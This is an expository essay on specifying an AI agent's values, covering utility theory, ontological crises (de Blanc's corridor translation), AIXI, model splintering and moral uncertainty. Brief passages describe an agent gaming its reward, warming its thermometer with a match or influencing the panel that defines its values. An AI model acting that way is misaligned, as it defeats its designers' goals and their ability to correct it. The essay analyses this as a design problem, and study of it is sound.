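# Specifying an agent's values under moral uncertainty and a changing understanding of the world

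## The standard way to give an agent values and three difficulties with it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. An agent here is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the standard theory, an agent has beliefs and values, and it should choose the option with the best expected result according to both. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind, who already have values, but someone has to write down an artificial agent's values in some vocabulary, possibly long before the agent has finished learning what the world is like.

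An agent's values are usually written as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show where the numbers could come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order would record that ranking, but order alone is not enough to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Their expected numbers are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's expected number to 5, so the second now looks better.

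To get numbers that do more than rank the cities, one asks the traveller to compare Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until the two seem equally good. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. On a scale where Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is then 0.75. This equals the lottery's *expected utility*, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, which here is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. The same method applies to other gambles. A ticket with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.6, so the traveller should choose Bangkok instead. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 80%, the traveller should choose the ticket. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so the numbers 1, 4 and 5 would rank every gamble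 exactly as 0, 0.75 and 1 do.

### What the theorems establish

All this assumes that the traveller ought to judge lotteries by their averages, which is not obvious. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason in 1944. They started from preferences among lotteries and imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
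- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes that lottery worse.

They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if ranking the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function gives the agent's own ranking. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

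The arguments for these conditions vary in strength. An agent that violates Transitivity might trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a small sum to get from C back to A, which leaves it where it began but poorer. Independence is easier to doubt. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais put forward a pair of choices that still troubles people. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a hundred-ticket lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The second is between a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and one in which 34 pay $2,400, with the remaining tickets paying nothing. Here many people prefer the chance at $2,500. The two problems differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option one picks. Under Independence, anyone who prefers the certain $2,400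 in the first problem should therefore prefer the 34 tickets in the second, so no utility function over sums of money fits both of these common preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage did not. Savage (1972), in the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, distinguishes states of the world, about which a person is uncertain, from consequences, which are whatever may happen to that person. An act attaches a consequence to each state. Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten; breaking it into a saucer costs some washing-up but protects the other five. Savage proved that if preferences among acts satisfy a longer list of conditions, including a relative of Independence,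 they determine both a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence. The person then ranks an act *f* by

$$U(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Both theorems give a designer a reason to use a utility function, but neither determines which one. Savage let consequences involve money, health, the well-being of others or the will of God, and used his conditions chiefly to check decisions for consistency, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, preferences could even satisfy Savage's conditions and still have little to do with the agent's actual beliefs and desires. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on how one might define good behaviour for an AI system, warns that even small errors in specifying the utility function can lead to bad results.

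Another, less obvious gap is that Savage's theory assumes a person has a list of states before choosing anything, each describing the world and omitting nothing relevant. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage's remedy is to replace the two states with four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the culinary fact. That works for a question the cook can already ask. Savage said he had no criteria for choosing the "small world" in which to frame a problem, and he suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience.

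### An agent that learns

For example, a controller might have to keep a tank of water warm overnight. The water's temperature is a *hidden state*, a condition of the environment that produces the agent's observations but that the agent does not observe directly. The *observation* is the reading on a crude thermometer. The controller also does not know whether the tank leaks heat. The water in a leaky tank stays warm only with the heater on, but the heater would overheat the water in a tank that doesn't leak.

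At the start the controller gives each possibility a *credence* (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 1/2. These starting credences are its *prior*. It leaves the heater off on the first night, and in the morning the thermometer reads low. A leaky tank would produce a low reading with probability 0.8, a sound one with probability 0.2. *Updating* means moving to the credences that the prior assigns conditional on what the agent has learned, so the credence in a leak becomes

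$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8.$$

If a night of warm water is worth 1 and any other night is worth 0, heating on the second night has an expected utility of 0.8 and leaving the heater off has one of 0.2.

*Reward* is the value credited to one step, here 1 for each warm night. *Return* is the sum of rewards over a whole course of events, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount of 10% a night, three warm nights give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Suppose the tank does leak and the controller heats it on the second and third nights only. Its return is 1.71. A controller that had known about the leak from the start would have got 2.71, and the difference of 1 is the *regret*: the shortfall between what the agent obtains and what an agent that knew the true environment from the start would obtain. (Decision theorists also use the word for the feeling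 of having chosen badly, which is a different thing.)

There is a strong case for learning this way. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent which maximises expected utility and updates as the controller does will always seek free evidence that may affect its decision. But the controller learns only about the tank. The designer set the value of a warm night at 1, and no thermometer reading would count as a reason to change it.

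### Utility as a function of complete physical worlds

"Warm water" describes an outcome loosely, and to be exact, a designer would have to say what outcomes are. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), by Abram Demski, describes one common answer, called "reductive utility", and then rejects it. Demski had heard the view in conversation but had not seen anyone defend it in writing, and admits the risk of attacking a straw man. The view has three tenets.

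According to the first, the possible outcomes are the possible physical configurations of the universe. A *world* is a complete set of facts about the basic stuff, whether that turns out to be quarks, strings or something else. The elementary statements about this stuff are logically independent of one another, and together they determine all other facts, including those about water and people.

The second tenet is that utility is a function from worlds to numbers. Utility can therefore depend on things the agent never observes, unlike in standard reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a reward signal it receives. The tenet also rules out any uncertainty about value once all the facts about the world are known, so any moral facts must follow from facts about the universe. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the utility function has to identify them from a description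 of the world in terms of quarks. Demski describes the function as containing a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector.

The third tenet requires the utility function to be computable. This means that some program can take a margin of error and a description of a world, which may be infinitely long, and halt with a number within that margin of the true utility. The tenet is included because an agent seems unable to use a utility function it cannot evaluate. But it also excludes some simple preferences about endless futures, because a program that halts has read only finitely many facts about the world, so the facts it has not read can make almost no difference to the utility.

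### Physics, morality and the unseen result

A reviewer of Demski's essay identifies three difficulties with a utility function of this kind: the agent's understanding of physics may change, the agent may be unsure what is valuable, and it may be unable to observe what it values.

The example of changing physics comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and laws in its model of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal, much like the tank controller's, is to maintain a certain temperature in some region of space. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The temperature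 of the region has not changed, but the utility function needs an input that the model no longer supplies, and the agent cannot plan until it finds a substitute. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its goal is stated in an ontology it has given up.

Forbidding the agent to revise its ontology would prevent the crisis, but de Blanc notes that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. A programmer could instead wait until the agent has learned a better ontology and write the values in that one, but this may not work either. Programmers can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand, and an ontology a machine learns from experience may be unintelligible.

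*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is valuable or right, as distinct from uncertainty about ordinary facts. For example, an agent that allocates a medical budget might have to choose between a programme that would add 100 years of healthy life among people who are already fairly well and one that would add 60 years among the very sick. The agent has a credence of 0.6 in the moral view that only the total counts and 0.4 in the view that the worst off have a stronger claim. It could know every physical fact about the patients and still be unsure which programme to fund. Under reductive utility, the agent cannot represent this doubt, because the utility function already assigns each world a single number. The designer can build in one moral view, but if that view is mistaken, the agent has no way to find out.

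Another difficulty is that an agent may never see the reward it earns. Suppose a donor pays for mosquito nets in a distant country. The gift may save a child who would have died of malaria, but the charity sends the same letter of thanks either way. The donor's values are clear, and so are the facts on which they depend. The donor can even study trials of mosquito nets and estimate the chances sensibly, but never learns whether this gift saved a child. The reward is *imperceptible*, meaning that it depends on the hidden state and the agent does not see it when it is earned. An agent that learns by comparing the rewards of its past actions therefore has nothing to compare, and its case needs its own mathematical treatment.

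### Valuing the inputs instead

One way to avoid the ontological crisis is to define utility over the agent's *percepts*, the symbols that arrive through its sensors. An agent may replace its model of physics many times, but the set of percept sequences it could receive stays the same. De Blanc's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

In each cycle, AIXI acts and receives a percept, which *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines as an observation paired with a reward. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that might be generating the percepts. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains that each additional bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI rules out programs that conflict with the percepts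 so far and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future reward under those that remain. No computer could carry this out in full, because AIXI is not computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as an ideal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler ones are weighted more heavily, though AIXI does not get the highest possible reward in each one.

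When such an agent switches from a classical to a quantum view of physics, it only shifts weight from some programs to others. The reward is still a number in the percept, and the agent still tries to make those numbers high.

The builders, however, care about changes in the environment. De Blanc objects that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by a system that the agent may try to manipulate. If the tank controller's utility is defined over thermometer readings, warming the thermometer with a match is as good as warming the water. Similarly, a donor who valued only a charity's letters would be content if it printed them and bought no nets. Whoever sets the rewards must also still answer the budget agent's moral question.

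The signal can include more than a single reward channel. *Model-based Utility Functions* treats AIXI's reward as a special case of a utility function over the whole history of actions and observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function, partly because AI alignment may require one that the user can specify. The controller's utility could then depend on ten separate instruments, which are harder to fool than one. But two worlds that produce the same history still receive the same utility, as do the donor's two worlds, one with a living child and one without.

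The three difficulties are hard to treat separately because they all concern what utility is a function of and what evidence could correct it. An agent whose utility is a function of its percepts can always observe the function's input, but it values the wrong thing. Defining utility over the water or the child makes the agent value the right thing, but it then has only indirect evidence or none, and a better theory of physics may not contain the terms used to write the function. The budget agent has a harder problem, since even a complete description of the world would not be enough to answer its question. Either its utility depends on something besides the physical facts, or someone has to explain what would count as evidence for one moral view over another.

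## An agent that learns its map of a corridor is wrong

De Blanc proposed a way to resolve an ontological crisis for agents with small, simple models of the world. For each state in the new ontology, $O_1$, the procedure finds the states it resembles in the old ontology, $O_0$, and bases the new state's utility on theirs. The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and finds out that there are five.

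### How the translation works

The procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states and run in steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. Both the transition and the observation can be random. Each action $x$ has a *transition matrix* $T^x$, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. A single *output matrix* $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A model with $n$ states, $m$ actions and $s$ possible observations has $m$ matrices of size $n\times n$ and one of size $s\times n$.

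The translation uses a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map is *stochastic*, which means that it can send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. The utility of a new state $j$ is the average utility of those old states:

$$(U\circ\phi)(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability of old state $i$ given new state $j$. If $\phi$ maps a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7. $\phi$ has to map new states to old ones because the original utility function is defined only on old states.

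De Blanc sets three conditions on $\phi$. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labelled. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning one is a relabelled copy of the other, $\phi$ should match each state with its copy. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly such a matching. De Blanc argues that the last condition matters in practice because both models should resemble the same reality, and therefore each other. This is plausible for a corridor that turns out to have an extra place, but less so for classical and quantum physics, which agree about many measurements yet have very different states.

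Ignoring labels also has a drawback. Suppose an agent wants to stand at one particular place in a ring of four places that all look the same. Turning the ring by one place leaves its structure unchanged, so the agent cannot tell from structure alone which place in a new model is the valuable one.

To find a good $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written $\phi^{-1}$ even though it may not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can simulate the other. To simulate action $x$ in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the old transition matrix and translates the result back. The combined matrix, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, should be close to the new model's own transition matrix, $T_1^x$. The two models should also predict similar observations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$.

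De Blanc measures closeness with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which expresses how badly one probability distribution, $Q$, approximates another, $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If $P$ is certain of an outcome to which $Q$ gives a probability of 1/2, it is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, and then chooses the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

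$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula in the paper has one matrix too many in each observation term, so the dimensions do not match. The terms above follow de Blanc's description in words.)

The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. Swapping them in the example with the certain outcome makes the divergence infinite. De Blanc always puts the models' own matrices first and the translated ones second. In a 2011 forum discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that nothing explains why this measure is right, given that it is not symmetrical.

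### Four places become five

The agent in the corridor can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four places are (0, 0, 0, 1). When it learns that there are five places, de Blanc thinks it should most plausibly still stand at the right end. Less plausibly, it might stand one step from the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. Any other goal would be counterintuitive.

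De Blanc searched for the maps by *hill-climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. The best of ten runs gave a map that sends the ends to the ends, the second place to the old second place and the fourth to the old third. It splits the middle place almost evenly, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second place and 0.496 for the old third. De Blanc reports the translation of one goal, and the same map gives the translation of any other:

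| Goal | Utilities of the four places | Utilities of the five places |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Stand one step from the right end | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) |
| Be as far right as possible | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3) |

The first translation matches de Blanc's intuition, but it is an easy case. The agent can see the right end in both models, so a utility function over observations would have given the same answer.

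The second goal is harder. In the old corridor, the third place was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, the first description fits the fourth place and the second fits the middle one. The translation gives full value to the fourth place and about half to the middle. An agent with this utility function would still go to the fourth place if there were no penalty for moving, but it might choose the middle if the penalty were large.

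In the third translation, the steps next to the ends are still worth 1 each, and the two steps in between are worth about half as much. A designer might have preferred four equal steps of 0.75. Both fit the old utilities, so choosing between them requires a further view on how values should extend to finer distinctions.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This overstates the accuracy in the middle, where the agent returns to the same place with probability only 0.276 and otherwise almost always lands on a neighbouring one. The translation also simulates movement from the middle poorly. Moving right from there leads to the fourth place, but translating into the old model, moving right and translating back gives the fourth place a probability of about 0.36 and the right end 0.496. Some loss was unavoidable because four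 states cannot keep track of five places. The translation can still give sensible utilities, since averaging utilities is less demanding than predicting every move.

The search found several *local optima*, which are solutions that no small change improves, though a very different one might be better. An agent that stopped after one unlucky run could have ended up with a different map and therefore different values. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. For two models with a million states each, $\phi$ alone would have a trillion entries. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, and de Blanc leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. Another reader in the forum discussion thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that it was too early to look for algorithms.

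### Keeping the old ontology

De Blanc's agent has to give up its old ontology, but some agents never have to. If a designer defines an agent's prior and utility function over the same set of possible worlds, the agent can only shift its credences among those worlds. The utility function still applies even if none of those worlds fits the agent's observations well, so the agent never faces an ontological crisis.

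De Blanc's own plan for practical use comes close to this. A programmer would write utilities for one ontology and translate them into many others before switching the agent on. The agent would then start with a credence in each ontology and a utility function that covers them all.

A utility function can still apply after it has stopped meaning what its designer intended. Suppose the corridor has five places, but the agent's prior contains only four-place corridors in which each move fails 1% of the time. The agent walks from the left end to the right end in four moves. Under its model, three should be enough, so it concludes that one of the moves failed. The model gives this sequence a probability of about 2%. Ten such crossings in a row would have a probability of less than one in $10^{17}$, but the agent would still believe the corridor has four places, because its prior includes no other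 length.

The confusion does no harm if the goal is to stand at the right end, because the agent keeps moving until it sees the end. But if the goal is to stand one step from the right end, an agent starting from the left end moves right twice, is 99% confident that it has arrived, and stops one place short. It doesn't crash or behave erratically, and it can't detect the mistake from what it sees there.

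A wider prior would remove the confusion. Suppose the agent also considers corridors in which one of the four places has two halves, so that crossing it takes two moves. It can now reproduce the five-place corridor exactly by supposing that either the second or the third place has two halves. No observation could distinguish these hypotheses, but the middle of the corridor is worthless if the second place has two halves and has full value if the third does. An agent with a credence of 1/2 in each would value the middle at 0.5, almost the same value that de Blanc's map gives. The agent has avoided the crisis, but its prior now determines the value of the middle, as $\phi$ did before.

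The same thing could happen with real physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical case in which programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei try to define diamonds for an AI that treats carbon atoms as fundamental. If this AI could never abandon its atomic model of physics, it would need some other explanation of nuclear reactions. One candidate is a classical world containing a huge computer that generates the AI's observations. The AI's utility would then depend on carbon in the world around that imaginary computer, and the AI would have no reason to care about diamonds in our world.

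So the objection is right that a crisis need not occur, but an agent that avoids one can still pursue the wrong thing. Designers could also avoid translation by defining rewards the same way in every ontology, or by giving the agent preferences over coarse propositions such as "the water is warm".

### How people cope

De Blanc suggested finding out how people reinterpret their values, since they go through ontological crises too. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, gives the loss of faith in God as a clear example. A believer's goals may stop making sense and have to be rebuilt. Wei Dai, writing on the same forum in 2012, thought this was a mild crisis at most, because removing God from a world of people and ordinary matter changes much less than replacing the people and matter with particles.

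Wei Dai's example is a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its utility function takes these as inputs. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics, which lacks those inputs, so the robot crashes.

People have learned the same physics without crashing. Wei Dai's explanation is that they never replaced their old model. They still think of a person as a basic kind of thing and of pain as something a person has, and they use physics as an extra tool for certain predictions. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a medical scanner and still worry about hurting the patient, without deciding which movements of particles are pain.

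This resembles the agent that keeps its ontology, and it works as long as everyday concepts still refer to the right things. Wei Dai doubted that they would in a future where minds could merge or have huge numbers of copies. Someone who thinks everyone's vote should count equally would have to decide whether a million copies of one person get one vote or a million. The everyday concept of a person doesn't settle this, because it developed in a world without copies.

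Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* suggests that a new theory of what the world consists of should, by default, leave people caring about the same things as before. Similarly, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun still has to explain why the Sun appears to rise. A function from physical events to values can make this default more precise. Physical events produce a person's everyday model of the world through perception, the model produces the person's value judgements, and the function joins these two steps. But the function repeats any mistakes in perception, and it gives no clear answer about the million copies, because the person has no clear judgement about them.

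*Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that discussions of the subject tend to use examples in which it is fairly obvious what people would want. Its counterexample is a person-affecting view of ethics that conflicts with relativity. Suppose someone holds that only people who exist now matter morally. Relativity has no single "now" for the whole universe, so whether a distant person already exists can depend on how the observer is moving. There are several mutually incompatible ways to repair the view. Wei Dai also took seriously the possibility that some crises have no good solution, because evolution built people's models of the world piecemeal, with no pressure to make their values translatable.

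### When a concept has more than one successor

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, later described a more general problem called *model splintering*, which happens when the features used to define a goal stop applying or no longer occur together. He calls extending the goal to the new situation *concept extrapolation*. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), he explained that the cases lie on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change of ontology.

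Some concepts have a single clear successor. Energy meant something slightly different before relativity, but physicists had little doubt about what should replace the old concept. Temperature has at least two successors: the quantity physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of heat or cold.

What a goal requires can depend on which successor to an old concept one chooses. Suppose an agent that aims to maximise pleasure over time learns about relativity. For someone travelling at 87% of the speed of light, an 80-year life lasts about 160 years by clocks on Earth. If the agent counts Earth time, it should send happy people into space as fast as possible. If it counts the time people experience, the journey gains nothing, and if it also has to meet a deadline on Earth, it should keep everyone at home.

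Armstrong's formal version describes a model by its features $F$, the environments $E$ in which it is supposed to work, and a probability distribution $Q$ over them. A better model has its own $F^*$, $E^*$ and $Q^*$, and a map $q$ takes some of its environments, $E_0^*$, back to the old ones. A reward function $R^*$ on the new model is a *refactoring* of the old reward $R$ if

$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))\quad\text{for every } e \text{ in } E_0^*$$

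This is de Blanc's composition with a deterministic map. But the equation only constrains refactorings on environments in $E_0^*$, so $R$ may have many refactorings that agree on those environments and disagree on new ones. Armstrong therefore looks for *natural* refactorings, which are simple in some sense, and calls a reward splintered if it does not have exactly one natural refactoring.

For example, an AI might learn from pictures of smiling people labeled with the word "happy" and unsmiling people labeled with the word "sad". A reward for smiles and a reward for the word "happy" are identical during training. Then the AI learns to change the words and can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. Armstrong and colleagues published a benchmark that tests whether an AI in this position can produce several possible interpretations of its reward.

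There could be many candidates. In a related experiment, the training pictures showed either two stacked zeros or two stacked ones. People see two features in each picture, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit would also distinguish the pictures. Armstrong suggests giving the AI more pictures without labels. If many of these show a zero above a one, the AI can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately while the curves within a digit stay together.

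This narrows the candidates but doesn't choose among them. Armstrong told Filan that the formalism may be too general, since it is easy to construct toy examples where extrapolation works and others where it fails. He thinks how far human values can be extended is more a question for experiment than for theory.

Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, treats an old model as limited evidence about a better one. Physics students first learn that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, which is wrong but useful. A count of healthy years of life might be a similarly rough model of what people value. If an agent updated on one of the rough model's judgements in the usual way, it would become certain that the judgement was correct. Demski suggests raising the odds that it is correct instead, for example from 2:1 to 4:1, a rise in probability from 2/3 to 4/5. The rough model's total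 influence also needs a limit, or the agent would eventually copy its mistakes. Demski thought progress here would help with ontological crises, but left the details unfinished and did not expect the idea to help much in situations unlike those in the agent's training.

Even in the corridor, it matters whether an agent notices that its goal has become ambiguous. Suppose it wants to stand one step from the right end of what it thought were four places. It is now in the middle of five, and moving one place to the right would reduce its utility by 0.6. Under De Blanc's translation, staying is worth about 0.5 and moving is worth 0.4, so the agent stays. It has no reason to ask its designer anything, because its utility function is already complete. An agent that instead gave a credence of 1/2 to each reading of the goal could ask first, then stay and get 1 if the middle counts, or move and get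 0.4 if only the fourth place counts. Its expected utility would be 0.7, compared with 0.5 for staying without asking, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 in utility for the answer.

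## An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right

The agent in the corridor could calculate how much asking its designer was worth because it treated a question about its goal like a question of fact. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes the general case, in which an agent has one rule for assigning utility, but the rule gives different values in different possible worlds. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in therefore doesn't know what is valuable. For example, eating cake might have a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald.

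Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 in each story, and can have either the cake or a pie that is worth 9.2 in every world. The cake has an expected utility of 9, so the agent should take the pie. If it could first find out who shot whom, it would take the pie in one case and the cake in the other, for an average of 9.6. That is 0.4 more than it gets by choosing the pie now, so it has a reason to read history books first.

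Arbital's second example removes that reason. Someone flips a fair coin inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy it. The agent's utility function is $U_1$ if the coin landed heads and $U_2$ if it landed tails. No observation can ever move the agent's credence away from 1/2, so the expected utility of any act $a$ is

$$0.5\,E[U_1\mid a]+0.5\,E[U_2\mid a]=E[0.5\,U_1+0.5\,U_2\mid a].$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility for an agent with a single fixed utility function, $0.5\cdot U_1+0.5\cdot U_2$. If the value of the cake depends on the coin, the agent takes the pie every time and gives up nothing for research, just like an agent that has always valued cake at 9. Arbital concludes that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

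Moral disagreement looks more like the coin, at least at first. The agent with the medical budget has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in its two moral views, and no measurement of the patients favours either one. A designer could tie the right view to something observable, for example by telling the agent that it is whichever view a panel of doctors and patients would accept after a year of discussion. The agent would then have a reason to consult the panel, and perhaps to influence its verdict. But this link is itself a moral assumption that the agent cannot question, so if the panel would settle on something terrible, the agent would count that as right.

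Reasoning might partly replace observation as a way for the agent to revise its credence in each moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares moral questions with mathematical ones. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1000th digit of π should have a credence of about 1/10 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. A calculation would settle the bet. People change their moral views after hearing arguments, so an agent might too, but philosophers have no agreed procedure for answering moral questions like the one mathematicians have for computing a digit. Unless the designer tells the agent how strongly each kind of argument supports each theory, the agent will act on the same weighted mixture of moral views for as long as it runs.

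### Averaging over moral theories

MacAskill and colleagues think that a weighted mixture is the right default. They use *choiceworthiness* for the strength of the reasons that a moral theory gives for choosing an option. To *maximise expected choiceworthiness* is to choose the option $A$ with the highest value of

$$EC(A)=\sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(A),$$

where $C(T_i)$ is the agent's credence in theory $T_i$ and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of $A$ according to that theory. This is the expected utility formula with moral theories in place of states of the world. (It does not require that an agent's desires match its beliefs about what is good, an idea that a theorem by the philosopher David Lewis makes difficult.)

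A simpler rule is to act on the theory with the highest credence, but the answer then depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires her to produce as much well-being as possible, and 0.4 in a view that forbids killing. Under the simple rule, she should kill one person to save ten. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The view that forbids killing now has the highest credence, so under the rule she should refuse, even though both versions of utilitarianism still recommend the killing.

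Sophie could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. That avoids the counting problem but ignores how wrong an option might be. In another of the book's cases, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and the reverse is true of option C. Option B is slightly wrong either way. B still seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain it is wrong. If an extreme wrong counts as −100 and a slight one as −5, A and C each have an expected choiceworthiness of −50, and B has −5.

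The most direct argument for the formula is that it would be strange to have separate rules for moral and factual uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt led to different decisions, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

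### The problem of comparing theories

The formula adds scores from different theories, so the scores have to be on the same scale. Suppose the budget agent's first view, which counts total years, scores the two programmes at 100 and 60. The second view, which favours the worst off, scores them at 50 and 80. If the agent's credences in the two views are 0.6 and 0.4, the programmes' expected scores are 80 and 68, so the agent funds the first.

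If the second view's scores are multiplied by ten, the view still ranks every programme and gamble as before, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the unit of the scores. But the expected scores become 260 and 356, so the agent funds the second programme.

Nobody can work out the right scale by watching the agent, because its choices depend only on credence multiplied by scale. An agent that has a credence of 0.4 in the second view and multiplies that view's scores by ten makes the same choices as one that has a credence of about 0.87 and keeps the original scores. New evidence doesn't help, because if both agents observe something four times as likely under the second view as under the first, the second view's relative weight quadruples for both, and they still make the same choices.

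Some philosophers think there is no right scale to find. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) quotes Edward Gracely, who called comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless", and John Broome, who thinks that most theories have no sensible average. But people seem able to make rough comparisons in some cases. MacAskill and colleagues make one about Peter Singer's argument that refusing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. They put the cost of saving a child's life through charity at about $3,200. It would clearly be wrong not to spend that much to save a drowning child, and they think it would be wrong even if the chance of a rescue were only one in ten. They infer that giving matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping the money does if he is wrong. A credence of 0.1 in Singer's view is therefore enough to make giving the better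 choice. They are much less sure of their intuition when the chance of a rescue is one in a hundred, so someone with a credence below 0.01 could perhaps keep the money.

This comparison works because the same $3,200 appears on both sides. It is harder to see what could serve as a shared reference point for comparing a count of healthy years with a rule against lying.

### Rescaling and bargaining

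One response is to give every theory the same influence per unit of credence, without looking for a true common scale. *Variance normalisation* does this by rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The budget agent has only two options, so each view's rescaled scores are one unit above the mean for one programme and one unit below it for the other. Multiplying a view's original scores by ten therefore makes no difference. The agent funds the first programme because it has 0.6 credence in the view that favours it and 0.4 in the other view.

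A drawback is that a view on which the choice barely matters gets the same spread as a view on which it is a matter of life and death. Measuring the variance over many decisions instead of one can reduce the problem, but then the agent has to know which decisions to include.

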